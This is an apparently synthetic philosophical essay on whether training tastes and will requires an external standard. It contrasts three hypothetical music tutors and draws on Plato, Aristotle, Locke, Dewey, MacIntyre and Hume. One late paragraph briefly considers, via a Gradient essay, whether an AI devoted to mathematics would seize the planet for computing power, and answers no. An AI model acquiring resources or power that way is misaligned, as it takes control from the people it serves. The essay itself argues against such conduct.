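# Does educating preferences require an external standard, and is it otherwise only manipulation?

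## What is it to educate a preference, and what would an external standard be external to?

To educate a preference is to change what a person likes or wants as a teacher would, rather than as a salesman or a bully would. Parents do it when they raise a child to enjoy sharing, and critics do it when they win readers for a difficult novelist. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about what makes this education. One old answer is that the teacher serves a standard he did not invent, so that the pupil comes to like what deserves liking. Opponents reply that no such standard exists, and that teachers only get pupils to want what the teachers themselves want.

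Suppose three music tutors each teach a fourteen-year-old who finds Bach dull, and after two years each pupil loves Bach. The listening tutor plays passages and points out what to listen for, such as the theme of a fugue returning in the left hand or upside down. The affection tutor is warm when the pupil shows enthusiasm for Bach and cold when the pupil does not. The paid tutor gives exactly the same lessons as the listening tutor, but a record label with a large Bach catalogue secretly pays her for every pupil who comes to love Bach.

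The three pupils now choose the same records and hear the same things in them, yet most people will still feel that something went wrong in two of the three cases. It is hard to say what, because the results are the same and the paid tutor uses the listening tutor's method, so neither the result nor the method alone can explain the difference. Bad motives cannot fully explain it either, since the affection tutor may sincerely believe that Bach will enrich the pupil's life.

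People care about how they came to have a preference, as well as what the preference is. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), a paper on AI systems that alter what their users like, calls preferences about this process "preference-change preferences". A pupil may be glad to love Bach and still resent that a tutor's sulking brought it about. The concept identifies what the pupil is uneasy about, but it doesn't explain which ways of changing a preference deserve that unease.

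### The terms

A *preference* is someone's settled disposition to choose or like one thing over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations and distinguishes them from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another. "The pupil prefers Bach to Telemann" can be true even if "Bach is better than Telemann" is false, or neither true nor false. A standard would connect what the pupil prefers to what is better.

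Some economists would doubt that the tutors changed any preference. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that habits, fashions and the effects of marketing come from changes in information, prices and income, while the underlying preferences stay the same. On that view, the listening tutor merely informed a pupil who had always preferred rich music to thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters that the refinement of taste is hard to understand unless preferences really change. The affection tutor's pupil is even harder for Stigler and Becker to explain, because the love of Bach outlasts the lessons and the rewards that came with them.

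*Taste* is the trainable ability to discriminate and enjoy, above all in art. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume called taste delicate when a person misses nothing in a work and can pick out every ingredient. He thought that practice did most to improve it, since a newcomer has only a confused feeling about the whole, while an experienced listener notices the merits and faults of each part. Taste can differ from preference, because someone may adore Bach while missing half of what the left hand is doing, and an expert who hears all of it may prefer Schubert.

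The *will* is the capacity to want and choose things because they seem good. We use it in keeping promises and choosing a career as well as in art. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes valuing a thing from believing it valuable. Someone who values opera believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees reasons to act on its account, and feels that all of this is warranted. In Callard's example, a mother makes an expensive trip to Bayreuth because she values opera. If her daughter, who only believes that opera is valuable, did the same, everyone who knows her would be mystified. Similarly, a pupil who can explain why Bach matters but never plays his music believes it is valuable without valuing it.

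*Formation* is lasting change, good or bad, in a person's tastes or will through upbringing, teaching or practice. Callard assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better. That assumption suits her purpose, but a sceptic about standards would not grant it.

*Conditioning* is formation by repeated reward and penalty. The affection tutor relies on it, and it works whether or not the learner sees any merit in the thing rewarded. It need not spoil the preference that develops later. MacIntyre (1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, imagines an adult who pays a seven-year-old in candy to play chess, with extra candy for a win. While candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. In time, MacIntyre hopes, the child finds reasons in chess itself, in its analytical skill and strategic imagination, and a child who cheats after that defeats only himself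 or herself. The affection tutor might claim to be doing the same. To assess that claim, we would need to know whether the tutor means the reward to become unnecessary, and whether a teenager can treat an adult's coldness as lightly as missing out on candy.

*Indoctrination* is teaching that leaves people holding beliefs or values without regard to the reasons for or against them. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, divides theories of it into those about what the teacher teaches, how the teacher teaches it, and the state the pupil ends up in. None of these separates the tutors the way intuition does. If indoctrination means teaching an ideology, none of the three tutors indoctrinates. If it means bypassing the pupil's reason, the affection tutor looks guilty and the paid tutor does not. If it means producing dogmatists, even the listening tutor might produce a pupil who refuses to hear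 any praise of Telemann. Ranalli's own theory, in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* (2022), is that indoctrinators teach, along with the doctrine, that it is disgraceful to take the alternatives seriously. On this theory, a tutor who taught that only philistines give Telemann a hearing would be indoctrinating.

Pavel (2026), in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk*, thinks it is hopeless to look for a neutral test. Children acquire likes, dislikes and aesthetic sensibilities through processes that nobody could rationally scrutinize one by one, and a teacher who strips the classroom walls bare to avoid influencing children still shapes them, only differently. She concludes that educators cannot avoid arguing about what is worth teaching. Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, defends the older consensus that indoctrination is a distinctive vice of teaching and rejects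 the objection that it is unavoidable. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because Hand is concerned with the non-rational transmission of belief, while some of Pavel's best evidence is about likings, which seldom begin from argument.

*Manipulation* is influence that changes someone's mind in a wrongful or defective way. Philosophers dispute what makes it wrongful or defective, and Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) finds that the field still lacks a wide theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm and the threat to withdraw friendship among common tactics of manipulation, which fits the affection tutor. Some theorists instead identify manipulation by a hidden influence or a hidden intention, which fits the paid tutor. The encyclopedia entry also separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question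 of why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. Noggle's *Manipulation in politics* (2021) classes manipulation as a form of power that is hard to distinguish from other forms, including persuasion.

### Four things a standard may be external to

A *standard* is whatever makes one preference count as better or worse than another, so that a person can be mistaken in what they prefer. A standard is *external* to a party if that party does not set it, so calling a standard external means little without naming the party.

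The standard may be external to the learner's present preferences, as any standard that guides teaching must be, at least in part. Callard rejects the picture of the student as a consumer who already knows what she wants, because a good teacher helps students learn to want something new. Judging the teaching by the learner's own preferences would also give two answers, since the pupil would call the lessons a waste of time at fourteen and a gift at sixteen. Callard reports an argument by Edna Ullmann-Margalit that a person facing a choice that will transform her core preferences straddles two personalities, each with its own reasons, so any ruling between them is arbitrary. Callard denies that this makes such changes irrational, but she does not deny that the learner starts out unable to see what there is to gain.

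The standard may be external to the teacher's will. When the listening tutor says the theme returns upside down, the pupil can check the score and find that it does not. The tutor is then wrong by a standard she did not set. The affection tutor's pupil has nothing similar to check, because enthusiasm counts as good in those lessons when it pleases the tutor.

The standard may be external to the culture or practice. By a practice MacIntyre means a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and with goods that people can gain only by taking part. Chess and music are practices, but tic-tac-toe is not. Anyone who enters a practice submits their "attitudes, choices, preferences and tastes" to its standards. He writes that a beginner who will not admit to being a poor judge of music will never come to appreciate Bartók's last quartets. These standards bind both tutor and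 pupil, but they are internal to the practice. Practitioners made them over time and can criticise and revise them.

Finally, the standard may be external to all human attitudes. A moral realist holds that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, and one could say the same of beauty. Hume's standard is external to any one person, country or century. He notes that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. But his standard is not external to all human attitudes, because he places beauty in human feeling rather than in the object. He explains the lasting agreement by the way human minds are built.

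| Candidate standard | External to the learner's present preferences? | External to the teacher's will? | External to the culture or practice? | External to all human attitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's own liking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The record label's sales target | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The standards of a practice (MacIntyre) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The lasting agreement of sound judges (Hume) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
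| A value that holds whatever anyone feels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A standard external to all human attitudes is also external to the other three parties. Otherwise the senses of "external" vary independently. For example, an eccentric tutor's liking is external to the practice of music but not to the tutor. The record label's row is the difficult one, because the label's sales target is as external as Hume's standard on every count and the paid tutor cannot change it. Yet nobody would say that the target turns her lessons into education. One solution is to count the teacher's employer as part of "the teacher". Another is to ask whether a sales target is a standard for preferences at all.

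### What any standard must do

A standard has to rank preferences, allow for error and guide correction. Hume asks for a ranking when he seeks a decision "confirming one sentiment, and condemning another". The label's target meets at least the first requirement, since it ranks buyers of the label's discs above buyers of a rival's.

A record label's profit fails as a standard for taste because a pupil who buys a rival's disc costs the label money without making a mistake. Sceptics about taste deny that any standard can show a preference to be mistaken. As Hume describes their view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so "all sentiment is right". He answers that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. This is persuasive when one work is far better than the other. But Hume admits that people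 do treat tastes as equal when the works are close, so his answer would not settle whether Bach is better than Telemann.

The modern form of the doubt is also named after Hume, though it comes from his *Treatise*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences explains that Humeans think reason can fault a preference only for inconsistency or for resting on a false belief. They argue that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them, so a desire can't be mistaken. On this view, the pupil could be wrong about where the theme returns but not in liking or disliking it. Hume's essay on taste suggests that a feeling may still be faulty if the perceiver is in poor condition, just as a man with a fever does not trust his palate.

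A standard can correct people's preferences only if they can use it. If a perfect ranking of all music were sealed in a vault, a preference could be mistaken by that ranking, but the ranking would help no one correct it. Hume describes how to correct a bad critic. We show him a principle of art, illustrate it with works where his own taste confirms it, and then show that it applies to the passage that left him cold. He has to conclude that the fault is his. The listening tutor works in much the same way, using what the pupil hears as evidence at each step.

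### The three disputed claims

The first claim is that formation aims at a standard. If the listening tutor is asked why she teaches Bach, she will say that the music is worth the trouble, and she will mean more than that she likes it. Opponents can agree that teachers talk this way but still hold that these teachers are passing on the tastes of their class or profession.

The second claim is that forming preferences without a standard is only manipulation, a charge that C. S. Lewis pressed against teachers who recognise nothing above themselves. This claim needs care because the three tutors' pupils all have the same preference, so any standard for preferences must rate them equally. A standard could separate the tutors only by what each would have done if the music had been worse. If Bach were replaced by a mediocre composer whose work the label also owned, the affection tutor could carry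 on as before, and the paid tutor would have every incentive to. The listening tutor would run out of things to point to if she were honest, though a fluent talker could claim to find depth in any music. This proves at most that her teaching depends on something besides her will, which the practice of music might be enough to supply. It takes further argument to establish a standard external to all human attitudes.

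One can also reject the claim and hold that openness and respect for the pupil's reasons make teaching honest, whether or not Bach is better than other music. Or one can accept the claim but deny that any standards exist. This leads to the power view, on which all shaping of preferences is an exercise of power, and formation cannot be distinguished from manipulation.

The third claim is that an *ineffable* standard, one that nobody can fully put into words or reduce to rules, would be enough. Hume gives this some support. He argues that even if no one had ever reduced the beauties of writing to principles, some people would still have judged better than others, though it would have been harder to silence the bad critic. So some judgments might be better than others, and some mistaken, even without a formula. It is more doubtful that a teacher could correct a pupil without one. When the listening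 tutor runs out of words, she can only play the passage again, and a pupil who still can't hear what she hears has to decide whether to trust her.

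## Is the will trained toward a good that it does not set?

A pupil who cannot yet hear what the listening tutor hears must take her word or give up. Plato and Aristotle thought everyone's moral upbringing starts in that position, because children learn what to enjoy before they can ask why. On the classical view, the training is sound when it brings children to enjoy things that are good regardless of what their parents like.

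In the *Laws*, probably Plato's last dialogue, an Athenian visitor to Crete defines education in terms of pleasure and pain. These are a child's first feelings, and virtue and vice first come to the child through them. A well-trained child loves what deserves love and hates what deserves hatred, without understanding why. When the child later learns to reason, its reason agrees with the feelings it already has. Plato calls this agreement virtue, and he calls the early training of the feelings education. In the *Republic* he assigns much of this training to music. Rhythm and harmony sink into the soul, so a child raised among fine songs and well-made things dislikes shoddy ones and later welcomes reason as something familiar. Plato concludes that the city must supervise its poets and craftsmen.

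Later in the *Republic*, Socrates describes education differently, as turning the whole soul around until it can look at the Form of the Good. The learner can already see but faces the wrong way, so teachers do not put knowledge into the soul as if putting sight into blind eyes. This learner resembles the listening tutor's pupil, who looks where she points. The child in the *Laws* is more like the affection tutor's pupil, who acquires likings from someone else. Plato assumes in both passages that the trainer did not invent the good, but the account in the *Laws* depends more on this assumption because nothing in its method would stop a trainer from instilling a love of anything.

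Aristotle used pleasure as a test of character. *Aristotle on learning to be good* (Burnyeat, 1980) quotes a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* in which a person who gives up a bodily pleasure gladly is temperate, and one who gives it up with annoyance is self-indulgent. An onlooker would see the same act in both cases. Aristotle credits Plato with the conclusion that the right education teaches people from early youth to delight in and be pained by the right things.

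Thomas Aquinas gave this tradition a theory of the will in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. He describes the will as an appetite for whatever reason presents as good, even if it only seems good. A thief wills the theft because the money looks good to him, and he may be wrong. But nobody chooses whether to want happiness, and people disagree only about where to find it. Aquinas compares this disagreement to taste. Everyone likes sweetness, though some prefer wine and others honey, and the best sweet thing is the one that most pleases the person with the best taste. Likewise, the most complete good is the one that a person with well-ordered affections seeks above all.

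A sceptic could accept that people want things because they seem good, but deny that anything really is good. Aquinas would answer that human nature, which God made, determines what fulfils a human being, so the will is directed toward a good that it does not set. That answer is only as convincing as his account of human nature. The comparison with taste doesn't help much either, unless we can tell whose affections are well ordered without already knowing what is good.

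People can also see that something is good without wanting it. Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, recalls John Locke's drunkard, who sees that he is losing his health and money but returns to the tavern because he misses his companions and his usual drink. Locke concluded that even a good we acknowledge does not move the will until we feel uneasy without it. If he was right, telling pupils what is good is only a small part of teaching them to want it.

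### From trust to knowledge

Aristotle thought that practice closed this gap, but he explained the process only briefly, and Burnyeat reconstructs it. Suppose a father tells his six-year-old daughter that it is fair to share her crayons. At first she has only his word for it, so she has what Aristotle calls "the that", the bare fact that an action is fair or noble, without "the because", which explains it. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks people who know for themselves above those who take good advice, and puts people who do neither at the bottom. The girl starts among those who take advice.

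She then shares in many different situations. No rule covers all of them, since giving a crayon to a friend who has none is different from handing the box to a bully. Burnyeat thinks that a learner picks up a general attitude from such cases that nobody could reduce to precepts. He draws on Aristotle's remark that people grasp some starting points by induction, some by perception and some by habituation. We learn by induction that all people breathe, and by perception that fire is hot. On this reading, we learn what is just by getting used to doing it.

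The girl takes the decisive step when she enjoys sharing because it is fair, not because her father smiles. Until then, Burnyeat argues, she may believe that sharing is just, but she has not learned it for herself. Learning that just actions are worth enjoying for their own sake means learning to enjoy them that way. She is taught the reasons last. Burnyeat describes Aristotle's lectures as meant for people who already wanted to act well and needed to understand better what to do and why.

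She may come to enjoy sharing even if she first shares to win a smile. *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* argues that learners need not start with virtuous motives, because doing a virtuous action can reveal something to them that watching others does not, and this discovery can change what they want.

To say that the girl learns or discovers that sharing is fair is to assume that it is fair. Imagine a boy whom bandits raise to enjoy humiliating strangers. Like her, he starts by trusting his elders, practises in a range of cases, acquires a feel for the work that no rule captures, and ends up delighting in it. He would also say he had found out for himself that his elders were right. Aristotle can distinguish the two children only by holding that virtuous actions are pleasant by nature, whereas the boy's pleasures come from how the bandits raised him.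 The boy might never feel any unease that would reveal this difference, since Aristotle admits that thoroughly self-indulgent people have no regrets. Habituation explains how a good that the will did not set could come to govern the will, but it gives us no independent evidence that such a good exists.

### Peters's paradox and the replies to it

The bandits' boy also shows why early training worries people who value independent judgment. The British philosopher R. S. Peters asked how a child could reach "the palace of Reason" by way of "the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". He called this the paradox of moral education and used the phrase as the subtitle of *Reason and Habit* (1974). Parents want their child to become an adult who acts on reasons, but a small child cannot yet weigh reasons, so the parents have to begin without them. The training may leave likings that no later argument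 can change, and it might even determine which arguments the adult will find convincing. Harðarson points out that the paradox is not a logical contradiction, but he thinks that any broadly Aristotelian account of moral education has to deal with it.

He finds a solution in Locke. Locke first defines freedom as the power to do what one wills, then describes a further perfection in which deliberation determines the will itself. When a desire presses, a person can hold off, examine what would follow, and so arouse a stronger uneasiness that pulls the other way. A drunkard who managed this on the way to the tavern might turn back, but few people can do it without training. Locke recommends mathematics mainly to make people reasonable, and he warns that a child who never gets used to obeying other people's reason will hardly obey his own later. On this account, parents need not choose between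 habit and freedom, because nobody becomes free in the fuller sense without the right habits.

This is a good reply, but Locke recommends two different habits. The first is pausing to examine a desire, and a grown child can use it to examine anything, including what the parents taught. The second is sensitivity to praise and disgrace, which Locke wants parents to instil "by all Arts imaginable". Here he comes close to the affection tutor. A child who dreads disgrace will learn to want whatever the household honours, and some households honour terrible things. Locke distinguished this sensitivity from virtue, calling it a stock on which to graft the true principles of morality later. That leaves open what happens to a child who never learns those principles. Harðarson notes that several commentators have read Locke's *Some Thoughts concerning Education* as authoritarian, and he thinks the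 book does look that way when read without Locke's account of freedom.

Vigani (2024), in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, denies that there is a paradox. She thinks the appearance of one comes from picturing habituation as mindless drill that parents complete before any teaching begins. Howard Curzer strictly separates habituation from teaching. Aristotle compares a soul with good habits to soil that is ready for seed, and Curzer points out that farmers prepare the earth before they sow. Vigani replies that Aristotle wants habituation to continue into adulthood, so teaching has to go on alongside it. She adds that Aristotle says habituation needs teachers, whereas drill would need only enforcers.

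Vigani's own test case is the habit of saying "please" and "thank you", which looks thoroughly mechanical. She argues that the way parents usually instil it encourages reflection. This may be because a parent who asks "What do you say?" leaves the child to work out what the occasion calls for. Vigani also cites the psychologist Wendy Wood, who says that an established habit can continue after the rewards that built it have stopped. Vigani counts this in habit's favour because a virtue has to be stable, but such persistence would suit the bandits equally well.

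If Vigani is right, children use their reason while they acquire habits, and parents who explain themselves give a child reasons to argue with later. Training is then less likely to suppress the child's judgment. This does not settle whether the parents are training the child toward anything good, and one influential philosopher of education thought it a mistake to look for a fixed answer to that question.

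### Dewey's burglar

*Education as Growth*, a chapter of the American pragmatist John Dewey's *Democracy and Education* (1916), is the classic statement of the opposing view. Dewey argues that education has no end beyond itself and that growth is relative to nothing except more growth. Adults tend to measure a child against a finished adult, so they notice mainly what the child lacks. Dewey finds this odd, since every adult resents being told that he has no growing left to do. He also thinks that when a fixed end lies outside what the pupil is doing, the teacher has to apply outside pressure to reach it, and pupils learn to conform and to dread the unfamiliar.

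Dewey can still criticise bad training without a picture of the ideal adult. He notes that a chick pecks accurately within hours of hatching, while a human infant needs about six months to reach for things with similar accuracy. But the infant learns by trying out many combinations of movements, and so also learns how to learn. Good habits preserve this flexibility. Dewey calls a habit bad when it is so cut off from reason that a person keeps to it against his own considered judgment.

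The obvious objection is that people can grow in bad directions. In *Experience & Education*, Dewey considers a man who starts out as a burglar and becomes highly expert. Dewey grants that the man has grown as a burglar, but asks whether growth in this direction promotes or retards growth in general, and whether it opens new directions to him or shuts him off from them. He leaves his audience to answer, but clearly expects them to say that it shuts the man off.

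That is surely correct for many burglars, who must hide their work from most people and so miss the criticism and company that might have improved them. But a more gifted burglar might study electronics to defeat alarms, learn Dutch to plan a job in Antwerp, and learn to judge the paintings she steals, with each job preparing her for something new. Another woman might spend thirty years in one village nursing a disabled brother. If we count only the directions still open to each of them, the burglar has more, yet few people would call her the better educated. Dewey could reply that the burglar has stunted her capacity for trust and sympathy, as she probably has. But then he must explain why trust and sympathy matter more than electronics and Dutch, and the idea of growth alone does not explain it.

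Dewey does appeal to more than growth. In the same book he asks why we prefer democratic and humane arrangements to harsh ones, and he distinguishes the cause of the preference from the reason for it. Schools, newspapers and pulpits may have caused us to prefer democracy, but similar causes have led other people to prefer fascism. Dewey thinks the reason to prefer democracy must be that it makes a better quality of experience available to more people. This is a surprising concession, because he also says that growth is relative only to more growth. "Better quality" is a standard, and Dewey uses it to say that some people were brought up to prefer the wrong thing.

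Dewey therefore still needs a standard for telling better directions from worse ones, but it differs from the kind he attacked. It is external to the learner's present preferences, because a spoilt child likes the indulgence that leaves him helpless at any task requiring effort. It is also external to the teacher's will, because Dewey expects teachers to use their greater maturity to judge where an experience is leading, and they can judge wrongly. But the standard lies within human experience, and it does not describe a finished person whom the pupil must come to resemble.

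The growth test only partly distinguishes the three music tutors. The listening tutor's pupil can listen to Telemann or jazz in the same way as to Bach, whereas the affection tutor's pupil may have learned mainly to watch adults' faces. But the paid tutor and the listening tutor give identical lessons, so their pupils grow equally, and the test cannot detect whatever is wrong with the paid tutor.

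### What only chess can offer

MacIntyre takes a position between Aristotle and Dewey, arguing that the will is trained toward goods that it did not set, but that these goods belong to particular human practices. In his example, a seven-year-old starts playing chess for candy, much as the girl first shares her crayons for a smile, and comes to value skills that only chess or a similar game can develop. MacIntyre calls candy, money and fame external goods. People can get them in many ways, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. Internal goods, such as the skills of chess, are not scarce in this way, because an achievement in a practice benefits everyone who takes part in it. His examples of such achievements are those of J. M. W. Turner, who transformed the painting of seascapes, and W. G. Grace, who advanced the art of batting in cricket.

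Kazakov (2021), in *Exclusion and Legitimacy*, retells the story with an adult. A guitarist takes a job in a music shop to play instruments he cannot afford. The owner, who also repairs guitars, offers him four dollars an hour more to help at the workbench, plus half the profit on any adjustment that needs no correcting. The owner hopes that the guitarist will in time come to care about the craft itself, with its particular kind of attention and touch. Kazakov adds that a dozen guitars of the same design can look alike but differ greatly in quality. The example illustrates MacIntyre's claim that people can recognise the internal goods of a practice only by taking part in it.

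In both stories, the teacher hopes for the change of motive but cannot guarantee it. Even when it happens, it does not prove that the new object of desire is worth wanting. Slot machines also start with small rewards, and some gamblers end up craving a thrill that only the machine provides. In a practice, as MacIntyre defines it, the pursuit of excellence extends people's powers and their idea of what they are pursuing. Playing slot machines is not a practice in this sense, because the gambler gets no better at anything.

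This sounds like Dewey's idea of growth, but MacIntyre ties it to particular activities and their histories, such as portrait painting. In medieval paintings of saints the face was an icon, and the question of likeness did not arise. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters recorded the heavy eyelids and lined mouth of a particular woman. Rembrandt then painted naturalistic portraits that were also icons, of a kind no one had conceived before. The medieval painters could not have named this as their aim. MacIntyre infers that a practice's goals are never fixed for all time, because they change as people pursue them. He thus avoids the static end that Dewey objected to, while still holding learners to standards they can fail to meet. He thinks that emotivism, the view that moral judgments only express preferences, cannot account for the authority of such standards.

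### Can a practice judge itself?

The standards of music can settle whether a fugue is well made, but it is harder to see how a practice's own standards could settle whether people should engage in it. Suppose Dewey's burglar belongs to a gang that has robbed banks for three generations. Its work is complex and cooperative, and its older members despise anyone who uses explosives on a safe that could be opened by listening to the lock. Apprentices join for the money and come to love the craft. The gang's work seems to meet every condition in MacIntyre's definition of a practice.

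MacIntyre might say that no practice can flourish without honesty, justice and courage. But his argument requires honesty only among practitioners, and the gang's members may be truthful with each other. He also doesn't require a single code of truthfulness toward outsiders. He mentions traditional Bantu parents who taught their children not to tell the truth to unknown strangers, for fear of witchcraft, and he counts this as one way of acknowledging the virtue. The gang could defend lying to the police in the same way.

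He also holds that practitioners can criticise their own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* notes that chess players have changed the rules over the centuries, and suggests that MacIntyre would see the changes as developing the principles of the game. Criticism of this sort improves an activity by the activity's own standards, so it would make the gang better at burglary.

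MacIntyre says that people without experience of a practice are incompetent to judge its internal goods, but they can still judge the harm it does. A bank's customers may know nothing about opening safes and still know what they lost in a robbery. If outsiders could not judge a practice at all, only people it had already shaped could ever condemn it.

Real practices raise the same difficulty in less extreme forms. Kazakov, who treats philosophy itself as a practice, discusses feminist and postcolonial objections to his account in a chapter called "Evil Practices", including the charge of sexism in universities. He concludes that followers of MacIntyre should side with these critics and that MacIntyre's framework can accommodate their objections. Part of the complaint fits easily, since a department that keeps out talented women will produce worse philosophy. But the exclusion would wrong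 those women even if the philosophy did not suffer, and a standard of good philosophy does not explain why.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay on what sort of values AI systems should have, describes how a practice can test and refine its own standards. Its main example is the mathematician Terry Tao's observation that mathematics which is good in one way, such as having an elegant proof, a strong theorem or clear exposition, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways. Tao tentatively conjectures that a universal notion of good mathematics may lie behind them all. The essay generalizes from his observation that in a healthy practice, excellent work reliably leads to more excellent work and improves the practitioners' grasp of what excellence is. It summarizes this as "promote *x* *x*-ingly", as when someone spreads kindness by being kind.

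This formula is more informative than "growth that leads to more growth", because it specifies what should grow and by what means. It also partly explains what is wrong with the affection tutor, who does not promote music musically. Practitioners can also discover that they were mistaken, for instance when a fashionable line of research leads nowhere. But a blood feud fits the formula too. Each killing provokes another, the families promote vengeance vengefully, and their members learn to detect subtler insults. A practice's ability to sustain and refine itself is some evidence that its standards are more than passing whims, but poor evidence that the practice is good.

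The Gradient essay considers a version of this problem, asking whether an AI devoted to mathematics would take over the planet to get more computing power. It answers that mathematical practice plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude this, though it calls the issue nuanced. It also warns that an AI supporting one practice might harm other people and practices. Its proposed solution is to treat moral virtues such as kindness as practices that apply in every domain and at all times. The bank robbers would then fail by the standard of kindness, however skilled they were. This verdict is sensible, but it relies on a standard from outside the practice of robbing banks.

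MacIntyre's account of practices is only the first of three stages in his theory of virtue. The later stages concern the shape of a whole human life and the moral tradition to which it belongs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards properly conducted politics as a kind of meta-practice, in which a community works out the best life for human beings and the place of other practices within it. The gang would have to justify itself in that discussion to the people it robs.

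This would handle the case of the gang, but a whole community can have a bad idea of the best life and train its children to love it. MacIntyre holds that every morality belongs to a particular society, and also that people can work out by reason what the best life for human beings is. These claims are consistent only if a community can be wrong about what that life is. Aristotle thought human nature determines which life is best, and MacIntyre came to agree with him through Aquinas.

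## Is taste trained toward a standard, or only toward what the trainers like?

Hume also appealed to human nature, but he assumed less about it than Aristotle did. In his essay on taste, he claimed only that human minds are alike enough for certain works to please almost everyone who is in a fit state to take them in. On this view, a teacher of taste helps pupils reach that state, and their own feelings then determine what they like. A sceptic will suspect that the teacher only passes on what she likes, or what people of her social class like.

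### The key in the cask

Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to show how one person's taste could be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen gave their opinion of a highly regarded cask of wine. One called it good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other liked it but noticed a taste of iron. People laughed at both until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

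The key proves that the kinsmen detected something their neighbours had missed, but not that the leather made the wine worse. A third drinker might have enjoyed it. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that the story lacks a link between noticing an ingredient and judging the wine. Hume supplies this link for art with rules derived from works that have pleased people in many countries and ages. If a certain kind of harmony pleases everyone when it is obvious, a listener who feels nothing when it is faint has a less sensitive ear.

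Hume's true judge has five qualities: good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The listening tutor trains delicacy through practice when she asks her pupil to pick out an inverted theme. Comparison matters because even the crudest painting has some lustre of colour, and a person who has seen nothing better will admire it. Good sense lets a judge see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose. To be free of prejudice, a critic must judge the work from the position of its intended audience and forget that the artist is a friend or a rival. Few people have all five qualities, but Hume calls the joint verdict of those who do "the true standard of taste and beauty".

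Hume requires judges to be free from prejudice. The paid tutor's secret income gives her a stake in Bach, so her praise should not count toward the joint verdict, even if she knows as much about fugues as the listening tutor. But Hume's requirement applies to judging music, not teaching it. The paid tutor's pupil has no stake in the label and may become an excellent judge.

Hume doesn't expect even good judges to agree about everything. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty because his passions cool with age, and Hume thinks no standard could rank these preferences. He says we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, for a temperament like our own. A tutor who insisted that her pupil prefer Bach to Schubert might therefore be claiming an authority that Hume's standard does not give her.

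### Who picks the judges?

If good music is whatever true judges approve, we have to find the judges without first knowing which music is good. Critics have long accused Hume of failing to do this. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's well-known version, good works are those good critics approve, good critics are those with Hume's five marks, and people with the five marks are those who approve good works. Admirers of a mediocre composer could certify one another by the same reasoning.

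Windsor thinks Hume's account is not circular. People can show good sense and freedom from prejudice in matters unrelated to art. Practice and comparison require a wide range of works, including bad ones. Delicacy is harder to establish, because a person shows it by responding to what is good or bad in a work. But Hume can find good art without consulting the judges, by looking for works that have kept their appeal through changes of government, religion and language. He can then derive rules from those works and see who notices when a work follows or breaks them.

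Windsor imagines two friends in the National Gallery in London arguing about which of two Caravaggios is better. One prefers *The Supper at Emmaus* until the other points out that a disciple's receding hand is far too big. A single oversight proves little, and a rule about proportion would not apply to a cubist painting. But if the first friend keeps missing such things all afternoon, he has a reason to trust the other's eye over his own.

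Caravaggio's reputation also shows how unreliable the test of time can be. He fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, a revival usually credited to the critic Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who starts a revival, so long as general and lasting approval follows. But if a critic prompts that approval, it is less independent of critics than Hume's argument needs it to be. Hume himself observes that many people have only a faint sense of beauty on their own but enjoy a fine stroke when someone points it out, and that each convert to a great poet makes further converts. Fashions spread in the same way, though Hume trusts that they fade and that real merit lasts.

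Windsor is less satisfied with Hume's claim that everyone agrees on what makes a good judge. Some dance music may sound best to drunk people, and Clement Greenberg, one of the best-known critics of modern painting, avoided studying a picture before judging it. Windsor therefore suggests that there are many aesthetic "worlds", each with its own shared feelings and its own qualifications for critics. Like MacIntyre's practices, these worlds allow a tutor to be wrong about a fugue but provide no way to rank fugues against dance music.

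The suggestion would not have shocked Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that readers who focus on this late essay miss how closely his views on beauty fit the rest of his philosophy. In the earlier *Treatise*, as Windsor notes, Hume says that things can please us through custom or caprice as well as through the constitution of our nature, so he already allowed that upbringing shapes taste. His standard requires only that nature shapes it too, and that time can separate the two influences.

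### Why listen to them?

In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what the true judges like, even if we could identify them and they agreed. A woman who enjoys sentimental ballads gets real pleasure from them, and it isn't obvious why she should give them up for music that pleases people with different tastes.

Levinson answers that she is probably missing something. Masterpieces have rewarded audiences for centuries, and the best critics are those who can fully appreciate them. When those critics recommend a less famous work, their enjoyment is evidence that it has more to offer than her ballads, and that she could enjoy it too if she trained her ear. The blogger mjzenz, in *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, follows Levinson and treats a standard of taste as a way of predicting which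 works will please us most.

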